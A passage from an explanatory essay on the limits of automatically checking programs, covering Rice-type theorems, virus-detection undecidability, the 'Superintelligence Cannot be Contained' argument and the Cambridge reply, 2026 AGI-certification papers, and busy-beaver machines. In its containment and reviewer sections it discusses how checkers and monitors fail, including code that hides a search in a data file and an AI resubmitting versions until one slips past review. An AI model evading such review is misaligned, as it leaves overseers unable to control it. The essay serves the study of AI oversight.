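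Still, for many deadlines, whether a program always meets them is undecidable for a more direct reason. The capped router can be changed so that, if T has halted, it waits until the deadline has passed and then returns a shortest route instead of a detour. As long as the deadline allows enough time for running T and for the search, the router meets it on every map exactly when T never halts on I. It returns the same routes either way. The bus in Fox's example needs an answer within one second. A tester can check that for any one situation by waiting a second, but whether it holds for every possible situation is undecidable.

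Asperti's theorem doesn't apply to the question of whether a program searches. It covers sets of programs in which membership depends only on the function a program computes and how its running time grows. A programmer can add a search through ten fixed numbers to any program without changing either, so no such set can separate the programs that search from those that don't.

### Sets that are only partly behavioral

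In 2019 Moyen and Simonsen proved a version of Rice's theorem that assumes much less about the set of programs. If a set contains every program for one function and no program for another, then no algorithm can decide which programs belong to it, however irregular the rest of the set is. Such a set is called partly extensional because the function a program computes has to determine membership only in some cases.

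For example, a company might accept every program that returns shortest routes on all maps, reject every program that returns an empty list for every request, and accept any other program only if it has fewer than 100 lines. This rule is not behavioral, because the line count matters for most programs, but there is still no checker that could apply it to every program.

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can separate programs that return 0 when run on their own code from programs that return 1. Suppose a procedure always finishes, answers "zero" for every program of the first kind, and answers "one" for every program of the second. It can give either answer for all other programs. We could then write a program that runs this procedure on its input and returns 1 if the answer is "zero" and 0 if the answer is "one". When this program receives its own code, the procedure's answer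 about it is wrong, so no such procedure exists.

For any program x, we can write a new router that first runs x on x's own code. If the result is 0, the router returns shortest routes, and if the result is 1, it returns empty lists. If x returns anything else or never halts, the router runs forever. A checker for the company's rule would accept the router when the result is 0 and reject it when the result is 1, because in these two cases the rule doesn't depend on how the program is written. The checker would therefore separate programs that return 0 on their own code from programs that return 1, which is impossible.

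Baldan and colleagues derive a consequence for sound checkers from this theorem. Suppose a checker always finishes and approves only programs that return shortest routes. It must reject every program that returns empty lists. If there were also a function for which it rejected no program, the set of rejected programs would satisfy the theorem's conditions and would be undecidable. But the checker decides that set, since it always finishes. So for every function, including the one that returns shortest routes, the checker rejects at least one program that computes it.

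The false alarms therefore can't be confined to unusual functions. If ten different functions would all satisfy the customer, the checker rejects at least one correct program for each. Baldan and colleagues correctly infer that a rejection gives no certain information about what a program computes. But a rejection may still be good evidence that something is wrong if nobody would write the correct programs that the checker rejects.

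The theorem doesn't apply to searching, for much the same reason that Asperti's doesn't. It requires a set that contains no program for at least one function, but every function has a program that searches, because a programmer can add a search to any program and ignore the result. The theorem also doesn't apply to a time-bounded trait, since no such trait is shared by every program for a function. Moyen and Simonsen allow other ways of grouping programs, including Asperti's grouping by function and rate of growth, but each new grouping needs its own construction like the router above, and it isn't obvious in advance which groupings have one.

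### Choosing what to record about a run

Baldan and colleagues give general conditions under which such a theorem holds. They start from an abstract semantics, which specifies what to record about a program's run on each input and when two programs' records count as equivalent. The record could be the program's output, its running time, or both. Recording only the output gives Rice's original theorem. Recording both, and comparing running times by their rate of growth, gives Asperti's version.

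One condition is that a programmer must be able to put a preliminary computation in front of any program and pass its result to that program without changing the program's record. If the preliminary computation never finishes, the record must be undefined. The other condition is that there is a fair interpreter, a single program that can run any other program from its code and produce an equivalent record.

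If both conditions hold, any automatic tool that rewrites programs will leave at least one program with a record equivalent to its original one. This generalizes Kleene's recursion theorem. For instance, no tool can change the growth rate of every program's running time, even if it is allowed to change what the programs compute.

The new version of Rice's theorem follows from this result. Suppose a set contains every program whose record is equivalent to program A's and no program whose record is equivalent to program B's. If a checker could decide the set, we could build a tool that replaces every program in the set with B and every program outside it with A. Each replacement would have a record that isn't equivalent to the original program's. We have just seen that no tool can do this for every program, so no checker can decide the set.

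We can apply this theorem to searching by choosing the right record. For each input, let the record be 1 if a listed search routine starts, and undefined otherwise. Programs with the same record then start listed routines on the same inputs. A preliminary computation doesn't change the record if we first translate that computation into simple instructions, as we did with T. The property "a listed routine runs on some input" depends only on the record, and some programs have this property while others don't, so it is undecidable.

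The argument would fail if we wrote 0 for every run without a search, because the record would then be defined even when a preliminary computation ran forever, which the first condition forbids. Baldan and colleagues give a similar example, the number of different variables that a program uses during a run. A property that fails the conditions may still be undecidable, but this theorem doesn't settle whether it is.

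All of this assumes that we can say exactly when a search starts. A library of listed routines makes that possible, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also includes searches that nobody has listed. To apply the theorem to that definition, someone would have to specify what counts as an option, a score and a represented objective in an arbitrary program, because otherwise a checker has no precise question to decide. If the specification counted running an ordinary breadth-first search as a search, but didn't count every simple calculation as one, "run T, then search" would again make the question undecidable.

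### When the goal is in a data file

The interpreter router runs whatever instructions are in its data file. Its own text contains no search routine and no destination, so a checker that compares the text with its library would approve it. Asking whether a listed routine ever runs doesn't help much. If only the interpreter's own text counts, the answer is no, even when the data file makes it search the whole warehouse. If the file's contents also count, the answer is yes for every general-purpose interpreter, because some possible file contains a search. A web browser would then contain an optimizer because it can run web page scripts.

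The same difficulty arises in the theorem of Baldan and colleagues, which requires a fair interpreter. Any correct interpreter is fair if the record is only a program's output. But if the record shows whether a listed routine in the program's own text starts, an ordinary interpreter isn't fair, because it can run a searching program without starting any listed routine of its own. The theorem needs only one fair interpreter, and a programmer can write one that starts a small search of its own whenever the program it is running starts a search. A reviewer can't expect the interpreters in real software to do this.

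If the reviewer has the data file, it is sensible to treat the interpreter and the file as one program. This is always possible because of the s-m-n theorem, a basic result of computability theory, which says that an algorithm can take any program and fix some of its inputs to produce a new program that needs only the others. The reviewer can then ask whether the combined program searches, as for any other router.

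Finding the search may still be difficult, because the file may not look like code. If an interpreter uses 17 to mean "move to the next square on the list" and 18 to mean "compare it with the destination", a breadth-first search is a column of numbers. The checker's library would need a version of each routine for every instruction language, and whoever writes the interpreter can invent a new language. The reviewer has to read the interpreter first to learn what the numbers mean. Reading it may also show that the file is harmless. If the only instructions are the four directions the robot can move, the file is just a list of moves, and no file can make the interpreter search.

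A file that arrives after the review is a bigger problem. The company could run its checker on each new file before the interpreter opens it, but the checker would still have the same limits, and it would have to answer every time the robot needed new instructions. The paperclip program is an extreme case, because it contains no search routine for a checker to find until the language model writes one while the program is running.

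## Virus detection and AI containment: two undecidability claims and the replies

An antivirus scanner is a checker that reads a program and decides whether it contains a virus. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no scanner can do this for every program without error. Companies built scanners anyway, and people have relied on them for decades. In 2021 a group of computer scientists used much the same mathematics to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. Researchers in Cambridge replied that engineers don't need a checker that works for every program, and each side is partly right about AI-written code.

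### Cohen's contradictory virus

In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a procedure D always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program is a virus. Cohen writes a program that runs D on the program's own code. The program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects another program if D doesn't. D is wrong either way, so D can't exist. The self-checking warehouse router makes its checker wrong by the same method. Cohen later published his theory and several experiments in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (1987).

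Rice's theorem doesn't cover this case, because being a virus is a structural property. Another program can print exactly the same text as a quine, but only the quine has copied its own code. Cohen's argument still works because it needs only a program that can run D on itself and then do the opposite of what D predicts. It applies to searching as well, if a program runs the checker on itself and starts a search only when the answer is that it never will. (As with T, we would first translate the checker into simple instructions.)

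Cohen's definition counts some useful programs as viruses. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, produces an altered copy of itself when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input. Cohen considered watching what programs do instead of reading them, but a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. To find out whether a compiler was about to copy itself, an observer would have to examine its input, which leads back to the original question. The interpreter router poses the same difficulty because its behavior depends on its data file.

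Cohen added that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. If every copy of a virus begins with the line 1234567, for example, a computer can refuse to run programs that begin with that line.

### A virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen proved that for every detector there is some virus it gets wrong. Each virus might still have a perfect detector of its own, as his remark about particular viruses suggests. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, ruled this out by proving that there is a virus that every detector gets wrong.

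Chess and White treat a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A detector for the family must finish on every program and return "infected" for members of the family and for no other program. They describe a family that has a candidate member for every algorithm X. The candidate runs X on itself. If X returns "infected", the candidate stops without spreading, so it doesn't belong to the family. If X returns anything else, the candidate spreads and does belong. Any proposed detector therefore misclassifies its own candidate.

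The family has to be infinite, because a detector could recognize every member of a finite family by comparing programs with a list. The result is therefore consistent with the point that undecidability never applies to a single program. Still, someone who has completely analyzed a sample of a virus may be unable to write an error-free detector for its other forms. Allowing the detector to confuse one virus with another wouldn't help, because a candidate that stops without spreading carries no virus at all.

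Chess and White did not think the false alarms guaranteed by the theorem would trouble antivirus companies much, because they are about strange programs that nobody has on a computer and no user would complain about them. Chess and White considered their virus undetectable only in the formal sense and saw no reason why a program couldn't detect it well enough in practice. To them, that meant catching every working form of a virus while raising false alarms about very few of the innocent programs that people really have. They thought Cohen's theorem was mainly useful for dismissing any product that claimed to detect all viruses, known and unknown.

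### How scanners live with error

Cohen had already suggested in 1984 that users might accept many false alarms and some misses in return for catching a large number of viruses. The industry accepted both kinds of error but worked hard to keep false alarms rare. Virus Bulletin's *VB Comparative* (2005), a test of scanners for Windows XP, used clean files as well as viruses known to be in circulation. More than one product lost the magazine's VB 100% award because it flagged clean files. G DATA's *Malware detection is hard* (2022) says that, for commercial reasons, the company's antivirus products cannot tolerate false positives, and complains that people compare them with applications that can.

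Scanners also stopped depending on fixed patterns such as Cohen's 1234567. G DATA dates that change at least two decades back, and Virus Bulletin's *Hype heuristics, signatures and the death of AV (again)* (2015) recommends scanners as one layer of security among several. Meanwhile, impossibility results accumulated. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur includes one on detecting behavior that starts only when triggered, which a reviewer of the dated router would have to do. The review then discusses what analysts can do in practice.

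The history of virus scanners is good evidence that a checker can be useful even when a theorem rules out a perfect one, but weaker evidence that anyone could build a good scanner for optimizers. A virus that gets past a scanner leaves copies on many computers, and antivirus companies can use one captured copy to help protect the rest. An AI system may write a program only once, for one customer, so there may be no earlier copy to learn from. However, false alarms do less harm in code review. A scanner that removes a working system file could disable thousands of computers, whereas a reviewer who rejects a program can ask the AI system for another.

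### Harm and HaltHarm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds, kept in a perfect box while experts decide whether to let it out. Someone reviewing a program that nobody has run yet is in a similar position.

Their argument uses two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and an input D, which represents the state of the world, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans. Control(R, D) uses the first function to block the run if it would do harm and to allow it otherwise. To show that no algorithm can compute Harm, they define a third program:

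```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any procedure that harms humans in finite time. The proof assumes that T is isolated from the outside world, so running T does no harm by itself. HaltHarm works like the delayed router, but it runs HarmHumans() instead of a route search. It harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem.

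Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that Harm would have to simulate the program's whole run, since it must make its prediction without hurting anyone. This claim is wrong, because a reviewer can tell without simulating anything that a program that prints one line and stops is harmless. Their proof doesn't depend on the claim.

The containment paper calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A box that never opens prevents all harm but does not satisfy this definition. The paper proves that no controller can be both sound and complete, which would mean keeping every harmful program in while letting every harmless one out. The abstract of the 2016 preprint says that "such containment" is impossible, and the journal version changes this to "total containment". Even that phrase could mislead a reader, because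 the proof rules out only doing both at once.

### From all programs to one AI

The theorem so far is about every possible program R, but a superintelligence would be one program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two with Assumption 2, which has three parts: R can simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program given its description); the possible inputs D include everything such a machine can run; and R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans.

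This argument is stronger than it may seem, because whether a single program does harm is a separate question for each of infinitely many inputs. Suppose R carries out whatever instructions D contains. D could then be an instruction to run T on I and afterwards call HarmHumans(). No algorithm can decide, for every such D, whether even this one fixed R will do harm.

But R must actually run what it finds in D, and must give it access to the harmful operation. Being able to simulate any program isn't enough. Suppose the warehouse interpreter has variables and loops, so that a suitable data file can make it compute anything. Its moves pass through a separate routine that discards any move into square 7. Whatever file arrives, the robot never enters square 7, and we can prove this without predicting anything about the file. (We still couldn't tell, for every file, whether the interpreter will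 search.)

Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of working only with restricted kinds of programs. They argue that superintelligent machines will have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as input and run code written in Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation. The point about languages is weak, because a programmer could write even the warehouse table in Python, which is Turing-complete. The sensors and the range of possible inputs are a more serious obstacle, because a proof of safety would have to cover every situation the machine might encounter.

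After the proof, the journal version adds that approximate solutions to the containment problem remain possible, though the best case would still leave an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The preprint lacks this concession at that point. Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet everyone uses smartphones. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, whose behavior could change as it learned.

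An error rate is only meaningful for a particular mix of programs. A checker that is wrong about one in a million programs picked at random could still be wrong about most of the programs an AI system would write, since those are a tiny and unusual fraction of all programs.

The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the paper, omitted the concession and reported that control would be "fundamentally impossible". In it Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the paper, argues that a containment algorithm would be unusable because it might never finish, and its operators wouldn't know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped the AI. But in the paper, the AI is kept in a box while the algorithm runs. Operators who keep the box shut until they get an answer are safe however long that takes, though a harmless AI might never be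 let out.

### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a response on 25 February 2021, partly because press reports had presented the paper as a proof that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences. The Centre accepted the mathematics, which it traced to Rice, but objected that the theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

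One of the people who wrote the response made the point more bluntly in a forum discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, writing that this type of reasoning "proves too much" because it would imply that we can't show any property of any program. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but less so of the journal article, which notes that the halting theorem still allows us to predict whether some programs halt.

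In reply to Assumption 2, CSER argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would choose programs likely to finish and help. CSER adds that a person with paper and pencil could carry out any program, yet we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

The comparison with people is less convincing than the rest. If someone agrees to work through T by hand and press a button when it halts, predicting whether they will ever press it is as hard as the halting problem. People seldom agree to such things, but an AI system designed to follow instructions might do so whenever a user asked. Whether CSER's answer works therefore depends on what outside input the system accepts and what it can do with the result.

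CSER argues only against impossibility in principle. It acknowledges that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and regards this as a great potential source of risk. Its position is compatible with Fox's separate complaint that containment may depend on more than a program's outputs.

### A reviewer who can refuse

A person reviewing AI-written code can reject a harmless program, whereas Control has to run every one. A reviewer given the delayed router therefore doesn't have to find out whether T halts. They can send the program back because a router has no need to run an unrelated computation first. If a reviewer rejects everything that is still unclear after an hour, the review always finishes, and it can be sound if an hour's reading is enough to establish how the approved programs behave.

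This favors the Cambridge reply, but the reviewer must then reject infinitely many acceptable programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit for the gatekeeping of AI agents. The limit may matter little for ordinary tasks if an AI system can replace a rejected router with another in a minute.

But CSER's argument also relies on engineers choosing how to write their code. The response points out that they can make it transparent, and that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Such programs probably take deliberate effort from an AI too, since a model that isn't trying to hide anything has little reason to write a program that runs a route search only if some other computation halts. The option of writing transparent code is less reassuring, because the reviewer receives whatever the model wrote,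 which may be a million lines that nobody designed to be easy to check.

The reviewer also cannot count on the program to avoid arbitrary subroutines. The paperclip program has a language model write code and then runs that code. If the computer has access to a bank account, some operations available to that code could do harm. Assumption 2 is doubtful as a claim about every possible superintelligence, but it comes close to describing this short script. The operator in the essay refused to run it. However, a customer who had asked for an AI agent might want such a program, so a reviewer could not do the job by rejecting all of them.

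Refusing a program can also create a problem if the AI system keeps submitting new versions. Suppose every version contains an unwanted optimizer, and the reviewer misses it 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An instruction to keep revising until the reviewer approves is enough to cause this, even without any intent to deceive. Real versions would resemble one another, so the misses wouldn't be independent and the true figure could be quite different. Still, a reviewer should count earlier rejections as evidence about the next version, or limit the number of attempts.

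A reviewer can also reject a program because it is hard to read and ask for a simpler one, which restores some of the choice that CSER's engineers have.

### The dispute in 2026

Majumdar applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026). He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and memory. He claims that no program that always finishes can be a sound and complete certifier of AGI. In his proof, whether an agent qualifies depends only on its behavior, and some agents qualify while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies. He concludes that an AI system can't certify its own generality, and that self-improvement plans that rely on such certificates are ill-posed.

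The proof has a gap because Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's certifier has to classify only agents that stay within the budget. If the budget limits running time, "run T, then do X" may exceed it, and the certifier then doesn't have to classify the combined program. Suppose the tasks are the 256 warehouse requests, each with a limit of 10,000 steps, and an agent qualifies if it returns a shortest route for at least 250 of them. A certifier can decide whether any agent qualifies by running it on all 256 requests and counting the shortest routes. Majumdar's stated conditions for the theorem don't seem to exclude this case.

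Even with infinitely many tasks, a certifier could calculate an agent's average score to any desired precision if every task had a time limit, because Majumdar weights tasks by how often they come up. If maps of more than a million squares accounted for 0.1% of requests, then testing every smaller map would fix the average, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. An exact tie with the pass mark might remain undecidable, but this would matter to few customers. The amount of computation would matter more to them, since the number of different maps with up to a million squares is astronomical.

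Gumbau Mezquita separates these two obstacles more clearly. The main theorem of his June 2026 preprint is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", which means without misses, without false alarms and with a feasible amount of computation. When the possible inputs are unlimited, the problem is undecidable. For a fixed, finite system, it is decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Nobody knows a fast method for all of those problems. The theorem doesn't rule out a procedure for a customer who accepts false alarms, because it only covers procedures that meet all three requirements.

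In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Alfonseca and colleagues' result among several on the limits of verification and monitoring. His claim is weaker than the title suggests, because he acknowledges that these are worst-case results, that narrow objectives may be achievable under restricted conditions, and that not every restricted system is hard to verify. But he doubts that any general procedure could certify alignment across open-ended conditions. CSER had agreed in 2021 that no procedure can accurately predict the consequences of running every possible piece of code, so little mathematical disagreement remains.

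However, he slightly misstates the result of Alfonseca and colleagues when he says they show that it is undecidable, at runtime, whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem is about predicting a whole run from the program and its input. A monitor that examines each action just before it happens may have a much easier task. For example, it can block every move into square 7 without predicting what the program will do next. Judging the later consequences of a bank transfer is harder, but mostly because it requires a lot of information about the world.

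The remaining disagreement is about whether people need general guarantees. Großmann thinks they do when a system operates in an open environment, because even a very small failure rate produces many failures if the system is used millions of times. The same arithmetic applies to Alfonseca and colleagues' small but positive error rate. If a company accepts ten million programs a year and one in a million contains an unwanted optimizer, it will accept about ten such programs a year. These would probably do no damage if they were only route planners, but they might if they could write and run their own code.

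## Short programs whose behavior is hard to predict

The delayed router is hard to judge only when the program T inside it is hard to judge. So far T has been either an unknown program or one based on famous mathematics, such as the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. T can also be a much shorter program whose behavior no one has been able to predict, even though every instruction is visible.

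### Busy beavers

The shortest examples are Turing machines. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. Its program is a table that gives, for each state and each symbol under the head, a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. If the machine reaches a blank entry, it halts. Here is a complete program with five states:

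| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Anyone can follow these rules by hand. The machine halts after 47,176,870 steps when started in state A on a tape of zeros. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and for the next 35 years nobody could prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

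In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó posed the general problem of finding S(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting if it starts on a tape of zeros. A machine that takes that many steps is called a busy beaver. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because we could use it to solve the halting problem for these machines. We could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it was still running after that, it would never halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963. Allen Brady published a proof of that value twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

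*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large online collaboration proved this value in 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. Most differ only in the names of the states or in entries the machine never reaches, and removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789 machines. The collaboration had to establish whether each of these machines halts.

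| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Run the machine for a while, or show that it has entered a loop | 175,373,810 |
| Find a closed set of configurations | 6,011,759 |
| Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reuse the proof for a nearly identical machine | 24 |
| Write an individual proof | 13 |

Loops include machines that repeat the same pattern further and further along the tape. The closed-set method is more interesting because it can rule out halting without predicting what the machine will do. A configuration consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. The method is to find a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that contains no halting configuration, and that the machine can never leave by taking a step. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever, even if nobody can work out where its head will be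 after a billion steps.

The individual proofs for the 13 machines took years. One of these machines enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Another has at most ten instructions, but its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

Earlier attempts relied on people trusting one another's reading. In his four-state proof, Brady checked the last machines by going through "voluminous printouts" and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that they never stop. The collaboration later confirmed that his value was right. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev released a program that left only 43 five-state machines undecided, but its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal were hard for others to check. The 2024 proof avoids this problem because Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified all of it. A skeptic who trusts Coq has to read only the 121 lines that state the theorem and its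 definitions.

### A six-state machine and an open problem

Reading and computing have not been enough for six-state machines. In June 2024, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, members of the same community discovered a six-state machine, now called Antihydra, whose halting depends on an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 8. An even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point in the sequence, more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers have appeared.

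This resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The conjecture is that applying the rule repeatedly to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove it for decades, and they have no general method for showing that such a sequence never does something unusual.

Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. It halts if a score that goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd one ever drops below zero. If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per step on average. The chance of it ever falling one point below its current level would be about 0.618, and the chance of it ever falling m points would be about 0.618^m. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate of this kind with m above one billion, which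 puts the chance of halting at about 5 × 10^−224394395.

A reviewer who found Antihydra inside the delayed router could therefore be confident that the router would never reach its search. But the estimate assumes that the numbers behave like coin tosses, which nobody has proved. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this sort have predicted that machines would certainly halt when they provably run forever. For some other machines, such an estimate helps little. One six-state machine appears to have about a 2 in 5 chance of halting. If a router ran that machine first, an expert could only guess whether the router would ever reach its search, even though the program would be only a few dozen lines long.

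### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Somebody may yet prove that Antihydra never halts. There are larger machines for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot provide a proof. These axioms, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory or ZF, are strong enough to derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A program can list every possible proof from them, one after another, and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, there is no such proof and the program runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so it cannot prove that this program runs forever. (Adding the axiom of choice, as most mathematicians do, makes no difference.)

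*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine of this general kind, which had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records. The record was down to 432 states by August 2025, and four more machines lowered it to 215 in October 2026. Discoverers used ChatGPT in designing two of those four, and people used Claude to help write formal proofs for at least three. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, whose table has 430 entries. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

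Most mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, so they would confidently predict that the 215-state machine never halts, even though they lack a proof from the usual axioms. A reviewer who received the 430 table entries without an explanation would find the prediction much harder, because nothing in the table identifies the machine as a search through proofs.

### Real computers are finite

Every real computer has a finite memory rather than an endless tape, so a programmer might object that these limits don't apply in practice. If the memory has n bits, including those that record which instruction comes next, it can be in at most 2^n states. A program that receives no outside input and returns to an earlier state must repeat the same steps forever. So if it hasn't halted after 2^n steps, it never will, and a checker can determine whether it halts by counting steps.

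The objection is correct, but 2^n is usually too large for the checker to be useful. A 64-bit memory, enough for a single large number, has about 1.8 × 10^19 states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 585 years to go through them all. One kilobyte of memory, enough for a paragraph of text, has about 10^2466 states.

A better checker can often avoid the counting, as the closed-set method does, but not for every program. An example is the bounded halting problem, which is to decide whether a program p halts on a given input within k steps. A checker can always decide this by running p for k steps, but that can take a long time even when k is short to write down. An eighteen-digit k is enough for ten years of running at a billion steps per second. Each further digit multiplies the time by ten, so the time grows exponentially with the number of digits in k.

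No checker can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose a checker is always right and takes fewer than k/2 steps on long programs.

1. Write a program q that takes the code of a program p, counts its characters, and sets k to 2^n, where n is that count. It then uses the checker to find out whether p halts on its own code within k steps.
2. If the checker returns yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the checker returns no, q halts at once.
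3. Add comment lines to q until it is long enough for the checker to be fast on it, and run q on its own code. The checker finishes well within k steps, so q halts within k steps exactly when the checker has answered that it doesn't.

The checker is wrong about q, which contradicts the assumption. So for every correct checker there are programs on which it takes about as long as running them. This is the usual proof about the halting problem with a time limit added, and it doesn't need an endless loop anywhere except as a way of missing the deadline. (In principle, a table could hold the answers for all programs up to some fixed length, but somebody would first have to compute them.)

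For a reviewer of the dated router, the result means that even a question with a time limit can take a lot of computation to answer. Whether the router will search within the next ten years is decidable, but for some choices of T there may be no practical way to find out except to wait. The theorem doesn't imply that such a T is likely to appear in routing software.

### Computational irreducibility

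In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram makes the much broader claim that almost any process that doesn't look obviously simple is computationally irreducible. By this he means that nobody can find out its result with less work than it takes to carry out all the steps. Most of his examples are cellular automata, which are rows of colored cells where each cell's next color depends only on its present color and those of its neighbors.

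The argument about bounded halting proves that some computations have no general shortcut. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, one of the simplest cellular automata, can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behavior. But the claim that irreducibility is normal is a generalization from many computer experiments, and a random-looking pattern doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

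People have now classified all the five-state machines, which makes them a useful test. Nearly 97% either halted quickly or entered a loop that a simple program could detect. One machine runs for 5.41 × 10^51 steps before looping, and its behavior until then looks chaotic. Even this machine has a shortcut, since people know where those steps end although no computer could run that many. Wolfram could reply that five states are too few, and Antihydra suggests that prediction gets harder quickly as states are added.

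Irreducibility also would not necessarily stop a reviewer from ruling out particular behaviors, because it concerns the effort of predicting exactly what a process does. The warehouse interpreter discards every move into square 7, so the robot would never enter that square even if the interpreter ran an irreducible program from its data file.

### How common such programs are

Whether hard-to-predict programs are typical depends on what "typical" means. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006), Hamkins and Miasnikov treated all n-state Turing machines as equally likely and found a fast algorithm that correctly decides halting for a share of them that approaches 100% as n grows.

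Some Turing machines have a tape with a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from the last cell, it falls off and the computation stops, but this doesn't count as halting. A machine with a large, random instruction table nearly always spends its first steps in states it hasn't visited before. Each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so the head moves in a random walk. A 1921 theorem of George Pólya implies that such a walk eventually reaches the end of the tape with probability 1. With enough states, almost every machine falls off the tape before it repeats a state. An algorithm can check whether this happens by running an n-state machine for at most n steps.

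So the algorithm succeeds because in nearly all the machines the head falls off the tape almost immediately. On a tape that is endless in both directions, the head can't fall off, so the proof fails. For that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle the question only for the roughly 13.5% of machines whose tables contain no instruction to halt, and which therefore never halt. They called the result's dependence on the model of computation unsatisfactory and compared it to random C++ programs, almost all of which would contain errors that prevent them from running.

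Results differ for other models of computation. David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) showed, in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, that almost all long programs in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made only of functions, halt whatever order their steps are carried out in. In combinatory logic, a translation of the same language that does without variables, almost all long programs can run forever if their steps are carried out in a certain order. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, considered languages so compact that translating a program into them from any other language adds at most a fixed number of characters. For these languages, every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt gives a wrong answer or no answer on at least some fixed fraction of long programs.

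These results are weak evidence about AI-written code, because an AI system doesn't choose programs at random. Programs that people write on purpose, or collect as tests, are better evidence.

### Programs that prove termination

Termination provers are tools that try to establish whether a program always halts. Researchers have tested them against one another for more than twenty years. Termination Portal's *Termination Competition* describes a 2003 demonstration where participants wrote problems on a blackboard, everyone typed them into a laptop, and a team shouted "solved" when its prover succeeded.

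A common way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that goes down with every repeat and can't go below zero. In breadth-first search, this can be the number of unvisited squares. To show that a program can run forever, a prover looks for a set of states that the program can reach and never leave, much as in the five-state proof.

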